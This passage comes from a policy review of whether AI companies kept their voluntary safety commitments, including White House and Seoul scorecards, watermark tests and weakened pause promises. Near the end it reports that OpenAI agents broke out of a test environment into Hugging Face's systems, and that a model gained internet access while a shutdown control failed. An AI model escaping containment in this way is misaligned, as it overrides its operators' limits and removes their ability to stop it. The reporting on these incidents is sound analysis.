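Purchasing rules can also leave security gaps at the developer. Federal agencies can use some frontier models through approved cloud services. According to Mitch and colleagues, this lets developers sell to government without applying all the required security controls to the systems where they build the models. A thief could therefore steal a model from its developer even if the agency using it followed its purchasing rules.

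Investors can act earlier than customers because they can ask for safety measures before a company has anything to sell. A developer that needs billions of dollars for computing power may agree to outside audits if its main investors demand them. But investors also profit when a company overtakes its rivals. They have the most reason to insist on safety when they expect an accident to cost them more than a delay would.

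### What would insurers need?

Insurers can reward safety by charging careful companies less. Suppose a developer has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing an accident for which its insurer would pay $10 billion. The expected cost is $10 million a year. If better testing cut the chance to one in 10,000, the expected cost would fall to $1 million, and the insurer could offer a discount of up to $9 million. In the earlier testing example, a company that could skip a test unnoticed saved only $2 million, so a much smaller discount would be enough to change its decision.

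The insurer would have to check that the company ran the test, which would also solve part of the detection problem. But nobody has good figures for the chance of an AI catastrophe. As a first step, Carpenter (2026) argues in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs* that the US government should require insurers to price the most severe AI risks, as it has for years with hypothetical terrorist attacks.

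Better estimates would not be enough if AI companies didn't have to pay for the damage they cause. A company that expects to avoid liability, or to go bankrupt before paying in full, has little reason to buy $10 billion of cover. Insurance for AI catastrophes may therefore need a liability law like the nuclear industry's before it can support voluntary promises.

### What crisis games can show

The five exercises in the study by Cibralic and colleagues are part of a tradition of crisis games at RAND. Girven, a co-author of the study, describes a series of 52 two-hour sessions held over about a year, using nine scenarios about artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most tasks). Participants played for more than 1,400 hours in total, which implies about 13 people per session.

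Table-top exercises can expose gaps that are hard to see in a written plan. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues found in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* that, during the imagined crisis, governments relied on whatever information the developer chose to share. They suggest that governments could use public funding and purchasing to obtain more. This supports the idea that customers have leverage, and it also suggests that governments should arrange access to information before a crisis starts.

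A game is weaker evidence of how companies will behave. Someone playing a chief executive can halt a release without losing any money, and the designers decide how dangerous the imagined model is. Interviews have a similar weakness, because people may sincerely recommend measures that their employers would later abandon. Cibralic and colleagues could use these methods to judge which actions seemed useful and feasible, but not to show whether companies that take those actions have fewer accidents. Their key takeaways also don't include a test for when voluntary governance has failed and government should step in.

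### Why do the studies rank voluntary rules differently?

Mitch and colleagues rated self-regulation lowest for security, but another RAND study seems to conflict with that rating. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) surveyed 24 American experts in January and February 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts typically answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's responses.

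Over three rounds, the experts judged how desirable and feasible 11 kinds of measure were. Voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks came out as the most promising, and mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who may develop or use AI as the least. But the experts weren't especially hopeful about any of the 11, and they grew more doubtful about the feasibility of most as the survey went on.

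The two studies' findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies addressed different questions. Mitch and colleagues asked how well each option would work if someone put it in place. The experts also considered whether that was likely, and saw little chance of comprehensive federal action within five to ten years.

Suppose a law would halve the risk of a catastrophe but has a 10% chance of passing, while a voluntary standard would cut the risk by 10% and has an 80% chance of widespread adoption. The law would reduce the risk by 5% on average and the standard by 8%. Someone could prefer to work on the standard while believing that the law would be far more effective if passed. These figures are invented, and a modest increase in the law's chance of passing would reverse the ranking.

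The researchers agree more about what companies can't do alone. RAND Europe and Mitch and colleagues both want independent checks on what companies say about themselves. Vermeer, like Cibralic and colleagues, sees a role for private groups, but would leave most decisions to them only when the risks are small.

Future researchers could test some of these ideas with real data. For example, if the US government required AI developers that sell to it to meet security standards, researchers could compare those developers with others that do not. They would also need records of each company's security from before the rule began to account for the selection effect.

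## Did AI companies do what they promised governments?

The experts RAND surveyed favoured voluntary standards, but these help only if companies follow them. Companies made promises to the White House starting in July 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024, and both sets are now old enough to check.

### How researchers scored the White House commitments

A year after the first White House commitments, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on each of the eight commitments.

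The White House text doesn't specify what a company must do to satisfy each commitment, so the researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using wording from the text. For example, they split the commitment to protect model weights into three indicators: whether the company stores its weights in a secure environment, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it.

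Two members of the research team independently judged 16 companies on 30 indicators, giving a source and a quotation for each of their 480 judgements. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. That rate of agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because two people answering at random would agree about half the time.

The researchers relied on what companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024, including blog posts, technical reports and model cards, which describe how a developer built and tested a model. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. For indicators about a particular model, they judged the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1. This approach treated companies alike and let each raise its score by publishing more.

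### How the companies scored

The average score was 53%, although other versions of the paper's abstract give 52% or 54%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%). Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. Apple scored lowest, with four points (13%), but it had signed the commitments only five months before the cut-off.

The companies did much better on some commitments than on others:

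| Commitment | Number of indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Share safety information with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Red-team models, internally and with outside experts | 3 | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
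| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

The two figures for model weights differ because of how Palantir, which sells data software and does not train frontier models, is scored. The average is 23% with the full three points the researchers gave Palantir by default, and 17%, the figure in their abstract, when Palantir is counted as one of 11 companies that scored zero.

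Default points also explain much of the high score for marking AI-generated content. Eight companies received all four points because their flagship models don't produce audio or images. If we exclude those 32 points and Palantir's three from both the points earned and the points available, the overall average falls to about 50%.

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps them market the models. None earned the point for helping citizens understand AI. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. They were also the only two whose published red-teaming covered every risk on the White House's list.

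The low score for protecting weights is worrying but hard to interpret. Describing defences in detail may help a thief, so companies sometimes have good reason to say little. Some of the companies that scored zero, including Meta and Stability AI, also publicly release the weights of many models, and the promise covers only proprietary and unreleased weights. Still, Wang and colleagues note that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so others could probably disclose more without weakening their security.

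### How much could hidden compliance change a score?

Google's score depended heavily on disclosure. It earned 23 of the 30 points: 2 of 3 for red-teaming, 3 of 4 for sharing information, 1 of 3 for protecting weights, 1 of 2 for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, 4 of 4 for marking content, 6 of 7 for public reporting, 4 of 4 for research on societal risks, and 2 of 3 for work on society's greatest challenges. The table lists the seven points it missed.

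| Missing point | Why Google scored zero | Could it have complied privately? |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming for all the listed risks | No evidence of tests on how the model uses tools and other systems | Yes |
| Sharing information with governments | No lasting arrangement described | Yes |
| Keeping weights in a secure environment | No information about its Gemini models | Yes |
| Detecting insider threats | No clear sign of a programme covering Gemini | Yes |
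| Setting up bounties or prizes for finding flaws | It only extended an existing programme | No, because outsiders need to know about a bounty |
| Reporting the results of adversarial tests | It described outside tests but not their results | No, because the promise was to publish |
| Helping citizens understand AI | No programme found | Unlikely, because citizens would have to know about it |

If Google privately did all four things that it could have done without publishing them, its true score would be 27 out of 30, or 90%. There is evidence that it acted on at least one of them, as Fortune (2025) reported that Google had given earlier Gemini models to Britain's AI Safety Institute for evaluation. This report didn't count towards the score because the researchers' rules excluded press reports. The rules also required a sustained arrangement.

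OpenAI would also reach 90% on the same assumption, because it could have run an insider-threat programme and given its trust and safety team real authority without announcing either. Google would then tie with OpenAI instead of trailing it by two points.

Low scores are even less certain. Apple's score would rise from 4 points to 13 if it had privately done everything it promised on red-teaming, information sharing and model weights.

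### Why did early signatories score higher?

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 45% |
| Signed in July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13% |
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum | 6 | 74% |
| Not members | 10 | 41% |

The first group had two more months than the second to publish evidence, but Wang and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, since both groups had more than 15 months. They suggest instead that the first group's business practices already fit the commitments better.

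The Forum may have helped its members keep such promises, because it publishes technical guides partly for that purpose. Membership also automatically earned each company two points, since the researchers accepted it as evidence of sharing safety information. But removing the two indicators behind those points only narrows the gap between members and non-members from 34 percentage points to 30.

The effect of signing early is hard to separate from the effect of joining the Forum, because six of the seven July signatories were members. The exception, Inflection, scored 37%, below the average for companies that signed in September. One company is weak evidence, but its score does show that signing early was not enough for a high score. The Forum's members also included some of the world's largest technology companies, which can afford more safety staff and publish more about their work.

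The study can't show that signing changed any company's conduct, because all 16 companies had signed, which leaves no comparison group.

Some companies earned points for things they did before signing the commitments. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI each got the point for external red-teaming because they had taken part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a public event in August 2023. They signed the commitments in September.

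### What a point can hide

A yes-or-no score doesn't show whether a company did careful work or made a token effort. IBM hired another company to attack its Granite model but scored zero for external red-teaming because it gave no details of how the tests worked. Salesforce ran 19 internal red-teaming exercises but also scored zero because it didn't show that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security.

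The researchers acknowledge that binary indicators lose information and that their search was not exhaustive, since companies delete old documents or make them hard to find on their websites. When a company's conduct was contradictory, the researchers gave it credit for the helpful part. For instance, Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

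Reporting from the time suggests that some points were generous. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reviewed the commitments a year after the first companies signed. Companies had promised to reward outsiders for finding weaknesses, including unsafe behaviour. Google, Microsoft and Meta had programmes that technically met this commitment but excluded important problems, such as ways to trick a model into helping with misuse.

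Evaluators disagreed about what OpenAI's programme covered. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that the programme excluded problems with the company's models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points for this commitment, on the grounds that it had expanded the programme to include these problems.

OpenAI also earned the point for internal red-teaming. But according to a Washington Post report cited by Transformer, it rushed through internal testing of GPT-4o in one week, and staff planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release.

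Wang and colleagues make three proposals for better commitments:

- **Make them precise.** Companies promised to "protect children", which could mean blocking images of abuse or keeping young children away from chatbots. A commitment should include a specific goal and describe what evidence would show that a company had met it.
- **Fit them to the company.** A company that doesn't train models has little use for a promise to protect its model weights. The White House did better with its 2024 commitments on sexual images made or shared without consent, under which Meta and Microsoft took on different duties.
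- **Let the public check them.** Companies could, for example, publish a report six months after signing that lists what they did about each commitment. Anthropic already has a web page that matches its promises to its actions.

The third proposal would help most with hidden compliance, but companies could still exaggerate in their own reports. Salesforce and Meta each claimed to have satisfied a commitment based on evidence that did not meet the study's criteria.

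President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in 2025, but the government did not cancel the commitments that companies had made to the Biden White House. The accord that six companies signed in September 2026 partly fulfills the third proposal because it provides for outside auditors.

### Watermarking: keeping a promise without much benefit

The highest-scoring commitment may be the best example of a promise that companies can keep without achieving its purpose. Companies promised to develop "robust" ways to mark audio and images made by their AI systems, so that people could tell them from real ones. They could use a watermark, which is a signal hidden in the content, or provenance data, which records where a file came from.

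The average score was about 84% even without the companies that received default points. Six of the eight companies whose models produce audio or images were on the steering committee of an industry group that sets provenance standards. But the White House did not define "robust", and the researchers did not test whether the marks survive ordinary use.

Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025) tested this on a small scale in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*. They generated five samples each of text, audio, images and video with industry watermarks, then made two routine edits to each, such as paraphrasing text, changing the playback speed of audio or compressing images. The table shows how often the watermark was still detectable.

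| Content | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 4 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Audio | 5 of 5 | 1 of 10 |
| Images and video | 10 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

For audio, they tested Meta's AudioSeal, the tool that earned Meta its point for marking audio. Changing the playback speed hid the watermark in all five clips. Someone who wanted to pass off a fake recording as real could change its speed in seconds.

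The test has limits. It used only five samples of each kind, and Nemecek and colleagues substituted openly available models for some commercial products. The White House promise also didn't cover text. The image and video results are encouraging because they show that watermarks can survive routine edits. But under the promise's wording, a company could claim to have kept it as easily with a fragile watermark as with a durable one.

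A watermark also needs a detector that people can use. OpenAI introduced a text watermark in 2026, but only in the European Union or for customers who choose it, and outsiders must apply to use the detector. Google has released tools for detecting its text watermark, but people must apply for the settings needed to check text from its commercial models. A newspaper that receives a suspicious article may therefore be unable to check it quickly, and would have to consult each AI company separately. There is a reason to restrict access, because anyone with unlimited use of a detector can learn from it how to remove or forge the mark.

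Nemecek and colleagues blame the companies' incentives. A company can improve its reputation by announcing a watermark, whether or not the watermark works well. A company that marks its content reliably may lose customers to rivals that don't. Partial marking could also do harm, because people who see warnings on some misleading content may trust the rest more.

Legislators have not defined what counts as an adequate watermark either. The EU's AI Act and a California law both require marks to be as robust as technically feasible, but neither sets a measurable standard. Until someone sets one, regulators will also struggle to tell a useful watermark from a token one.

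### Who met the Seoul deadline?

The Seoul commitments were easier to check because the promised safety frameworks were due by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. In its framework, each company had to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable and explain how it would keep its models below that level. If it could not do so, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

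METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps a list of published frameworks called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The list includes ten of the original 16 signatories, although xAI had at first published only a draft. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), updated that December, describes what each framework contained. The table combines the two sources.

| What the company had published | Original signatories |
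|---|---|
| A framework with risk thresholds and conditions for halting both development and release | Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| A framework without at least one of these | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| A related document, but no full framework for severe risks | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework on METR's list | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

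Ten of the 16 published a framework, but only six of those frameworks had all three elements. Amazon and xAI, for example, set conditions for halting a release but not for halting development. Of the four more companies that signed after the Seoul summit, Magic and Nvidia published frameworks, while 01.AI and Minimax did not.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, gave a harsher assessment when the deadline passed. It found that ten of the 16 companies had not fulfilled every part of the promise, including Meta and xAI, which had both published something. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The group found the risk thresholds vague at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. Its grades partly reflect its own view of what a good framework contains, whereas METR recorded only whether each element was present.

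The Seoul promise probably led some companies to publish frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released theirs before the summit, so the promise can't explain those. But the other seven companies published afterwards, several within days of the deadline. Some might have done so anyway, to match their competitors or prepare for regulation. The timing is still better evidence of an effect than anything in the White House scores, because it shows companies acting when a specific promise was due.

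Publishing a framework doesn't show that a company follows it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (November 2025) rated Anthropic's and xAI's frameworks as substantially implemented, based on the companies' own survey answers. Implementation was still in progress at OpenAI and its extent was unclear at Google DeepMind and Meta. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, also counted Zhipu as having published a framework, but METR did not.

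By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that these had "weak teeth", because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear account of who makes decisions. Legal deadlines were approaching in the United States and Europe, so the companies may have been responding more to the law than to their promises in Seoul.

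A company can also weaken its framework without breaking the Seoul promise, as long as it publicly explains the change. Anthropic's framework has gone through five versions since February 2026, according to METR's *Published company policies*.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The Seoul companies also promised to be open about the risks of particular models. In 2025, Google's critics accused it of breaking that promise with Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model. TIME reported most of the sequence of events:

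- On 25 March, Google released the model without a model card or safety report. Within days, it was available to all free users of Gemini, who numbered in the hundreds of millions.
- On 3 April, a Google executive explained that the release was "experimental" and that the company had already run safety tests.
- On 16 April, Google published a short model card with only a brief section on safety.
- On 28 April, it added a 17-page document with specific test results. These showed significant improvements in areas such as hacking, but not yet to a dangerous level.
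- On 29 August, 60 British members of parliament accused Google of breaking its promises, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI.

Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. It said outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), had rigorously checked Gemini 2.5. But it told TIME that the institute had received the model only after the model was released.

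Whether Google broke its promise depends on which part of the Seoul text we apply. The complaint that it reported late is reasonable but doesn't prove a breach, because signatories promised to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and limitations without saying when. Most people would expect a safety report by the time the public can use a model, since users can't take its findings into account until they can read them. But Google can reply that it did report, and that it never promised to do so on the day of release.

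The lack of government testing before release matters more for safety, because an institute that receives a model after release can't warn the company to delay it. But the Seoul text largely lets the company choose who tests its models and when, so this isn't clearly a breach either.

Google's position is weakest on disclosure. In Seoul, it promised to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments took part in assessing its models. In April, it did not answer when Fortune asked whether the British or American institute had evaluated Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 28 April document mentioned outside testers but did not name them. Google confirmed the British institute's role only in August, five months after the model's release. The Seoul text sets no deadline, but not answering when asked is hard to reconcile with the promise.

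TIME and *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) both reported similar lapses at other companies. OpenAI published its safety report on Deep Research, a research tool, 22 days after releasing it. Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's first one. xAI had still not published a safety report more than a month after releasing Grok 4. PauseAI's British director said the group had concentrated on Google because Google DeepMind is headquartered in London.

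OpenAI also declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". The Seoul commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and OpenAI had stronger models at the time. OpenAI could therefore plausibly argue that the commitments did not cover GPT-4.1, even though many people would use it.

The dispute had some effect, because Google eventually disclosed facts it had withheld. The members of parliament would have had a weaker case against Google if it had made no public promise. But Google faced no penalty, and the model had been in public use for months by the time the company answered.

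The letter asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and disclose the names of its outside testers and the dates of their tests. These requests resemble Wang and colleagues' first proposal, that commitments should be precise. Under such terms, Google could not have justified releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a report by calling the model "experimental."

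## Do companies keep their own safety policies when keeping them is costly?

Google could probably have published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro on time at little cost. Companies also promise in their safety frameworks to stop training a model, or withhold it, if their safeguards are not good enough, and that promise would cost far more to keep. By 2026, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were approaching the danger levels in their frameworks, and both companies had already changed what they promised to do when a model reached those levels.

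### From a test result to a decision

A safety framework links dangerous capabilities to safeguards and describes how the company will test for those capabilities and decide how to respond to the results. Anthropic (2023) published an early example, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sorted models into AI Safety Levels. A model reached level 3 (ASL-3) if, for example, access to it would substantially increase the risk of a catastrophic attack compared with search engines and textbooks.

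Anthropic promised to test for such abilities during training. It also promised to strengthen its protections against theft before training an ASL-3 model and against misuse before releasing one, and to pause if it could not do so in time.

The test results can be hard to interpret. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge it can run, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic also supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous too, and more powerful models appear before such studies finish.

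OpenAI faced similar doubt in August 2026 about Astra, a model it had not yet released. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. Both companies responded by adding safeguards, but a company in more of a hurry could treat the same doubt as a reason to continue.

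The people who make this decision usually run the company. Under the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors. The assessment needs both bodies' approval only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

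OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute could not tell who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. They also noted that Meta's framework gives the company's board no power over release decisions.

Companies also control changes to their policies. At Anthropic, the same two officials propose a change and the board approves it after consulting the trust. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, but nobody outside the company has to approve it.

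Some of Anthropic's revisions have added oversight. In April 2026, it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. Other revisions have removed a requirement shortly before it would have applied. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its tests for level 4 before it trained a level 3 model. It dropped this promise in March 2025, calling the approach unnecessarily complex, and began using level 3 safeguards two months later.

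### How the promises to pause changed

All four of the leading American developers in the table have made their promises less firm since they first published them.

| Company | Original promise | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: pause training or delay release whenever safeguards fall behind | February 2026: promise a delay only in certain situations, which depend on competitors |
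| OpenAI | December 2023: release only models with "medium" risk or lower after safeguards, and stop developing any above "high" | April 2025: may adjust requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: put development or release on hold, or add other protections, if a model reaches a warning level before safeguards are ready | February 2025: may follow the framework only if other developers adopt similar measures |
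| Meta | February 2025: stop developing a model with "critical" risk and withhold one with "high" risk | By June 2026: the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that Meta had retreated from this promise |

Anthropic's change attracted the most attention because its original promise had been so clear. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement for the British government, called the pause perhaps the most notable part of the company's policy. A footnote in the 2023 policy added that even if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, it would not be acceptable for Anthropic's to do so. In May 2025, Anthropic still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

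Version 3.0 replaced this on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now promises to delay only what it calls "highly capable" models, and only in two of the three situations below.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
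| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has such a model, or soon will, and cannot make that argument | No promise to delay |

Competition is most dangerous in the last situation. Anthropic would also have no duty to delay if it could not get enough evidence about its competitors, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

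The definition of "highly capable" narrows the promise further. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI is dramatically accelerating AI progress. The second test generally requires the overall pace of progress to double. If AI tools doubled the pace while a chip shortage halved it, progress would continue at its old speed. Under a July 2026 clarification, the model would then not meet this test, however much of the research it was doing.

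Anthropic kept some promises that do not depend on anyone else. It says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons.

### Is it reasonable to wait for competitors?

Anthropic mainly argues that one company cannot control the total risk. If it paused while careless developers continued, they would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. It also points out that governments have been slow to act and that a company may be unable to build some safeguards alone. For instance, a RAND report found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

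Anthropic could have technically kept its old promise by defining the safeguards for higher levels so loosely that they were easy to meet. It rejected this option because such loose definitions would have undermined the policy's purpose. A modest promise that a company intends to keep may well be more useful than an ambitious one it expects to break.

But Anthropic knew in 2023 that competitors might be less careful, and it promised to pause anyway. It also acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", which means it withdrew its promise before anyone could see whether it would keep it.

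Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. For example, a researcher might have joined Anthropic because of the promised pause, or a legislator might have seen a new law as less urgent. The policy always allowed revisions, so Anthropic followed its own rules in changing it, but that does not help people who acted on the earlier version.

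OpenAI's clause on competitors is stricter than it first appears, because OpenAI says that before relaxing its requirements it would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause still drew criticism, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met the conditions. The check on overall risk may also be easy to pass, because a second dangerous model adds less risk when criminals can already use the first.

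Companies whose safety promises depend on what their competitors do can all keep those promises without restraining themselves. If five companies each promise to pause only when the other four do, and all five continue, none has broken its promise. The same promises would also allow all five to pause, if each could be sure that the others had stopped.

Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all said in 2026 that they supported having the option of a coordinated slowdown. According to the Future of Life Institute, their proposals did not settle what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would judge. In December, OpenAI called for shared rules requiring developers to show that their safeguards worked before crossing agreed limits. The proposal did not define the first limit, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

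### How an outside panel graded the companies

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index is the broadest comparison of these companies' safety practices. Seven outside experts graded nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators, collected up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. The table shows each company's overall grade and its grade for safety frameworks, one of six subjects.

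| Company | Overall score (out of 4.3) | Overall grade | Safety framework grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

No company scored above a C+. The institute gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text, but the ranking is the same either way. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) had not published a safety framework.

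The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. One reviewer said Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said on the Future of Life Institute's website that companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Anthropic would dispute this, because it still promises to explain publicly why its models' benefits justify their risks.

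The grades reflect the reviewers' judgement of what companies do and disclose, not how much harm their models cause. Reviewers could weight the indicators within each subject as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. The institute also admits it could not verify what companies said about themselves.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several reviewers share the concerns about AI risk that the institute campaigns on. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release their model weights, arguing that its customers can add their own safety controls. These points matter more for the grades than for the finding about pauses. Anyone can check that finding for Anthropic and OpenAI by comparing their old and new policies.

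The index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment. In the same month, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's high rank clearly did not mean that it had its models under control. But the reviewers had warned that companies paid too little attention to the risks of using models internally before release, and the break-in happened during internal testing.

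### Anthropic's stronger safeguards

In May 2025, Anthropic kept an important part of its original policy by activating ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, although it was unsure whether its models had crossed the threshold that required them and could have argued for waiting. The safeguards included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic says the policy led it to develop better classifiers.

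Anthropic made the standard easier to meet that same month. Its security rules already did not cover theft by highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and on 14 May it extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders under a state's control. Anthropic argued that the main danger from these models came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that few employees would be able to steal a model. That may be right, but the timing makes it hard to say how much of the original promise Anthropic kept.

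By Anthropic's own account, the safeguards came at "reasonable costs", and it could still sell the model. This is useful evidence that a company will accept a moderate burden to keep a promise, but not that Anthropic would have kept its promise to stop training.

Anthropic (2026) also admits to several smaller lapses in the policy's first year, including a round of tests that finished three days late and others that left out basic techniques for revealing a model's full abilities. The company judged that none had created much risk. It responded to the missed deadline partly by extending the time between rounds of testing from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests were worse.

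### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI went further in the summer of 2026. On 18 August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run of this kind remained on hold. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety concerns.

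The Astra case was close to a direct test of OpenAI's framework, which committed the company to pausing development of any model that reached the Critical level until it had worked out further safeguards. OpenAI said only that Astra might have reached that level. It stopped a significant share of its work on Astra but let some training and testing continue under stricter security. Whether OpenAI kept its commitment therefore depends partly on whether the commitment covers a model that only might have reached the Critical level.

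The new safeguards were expensive. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. Unlike the two-week pause, this cost continues for as long as OpenAI keeps the monitoring system.

Anthropic did not join the pause. It argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that would make one necessary (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026) and pointed to a 186-page risk report (The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*). OpenAI slowed down while its closest competitor continued, even though OpenAI's framework had allowed it to relax its rules in response to competitors. This case shows that the wording of a policy does not always predict what a company will do.

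The second pause was broader. After a research model gained limited internet access on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a control meant to shut the model down had also failed. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has a system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

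OpenAI later said that pausing had hurt its competitive position. But the pause lasted only 11 days. If the six-month halt in the earlier hypothetical example cost $1 billion, 11 days at the same rate would cost about $60 million. OpenAI also had strong reasons of its own to stop, because a model that escapes its controls can damage the company's systems and expose it to lawsuits. As with chemical plant accidents, the danger to the company may explain its caution better than any promise does.

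In its August announcement, OpenAI also said it planned to rewrite its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had written most of the framework in 2023 and that its models were now approaching or reaching the framework's highest levels. The company said the new version would cover more of the training process. A company should update its rules as it learns from experience, but it is most tempted to loosen them when they begin to restrict it. Outsiders can judge the new framework by whether it still requires OpenAI to stop at a definite point.

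In September, OpenAI proposed that developers be required to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", so this was a goal and not yet a rule that OpenAI could break.

### Moonshot's less capable model

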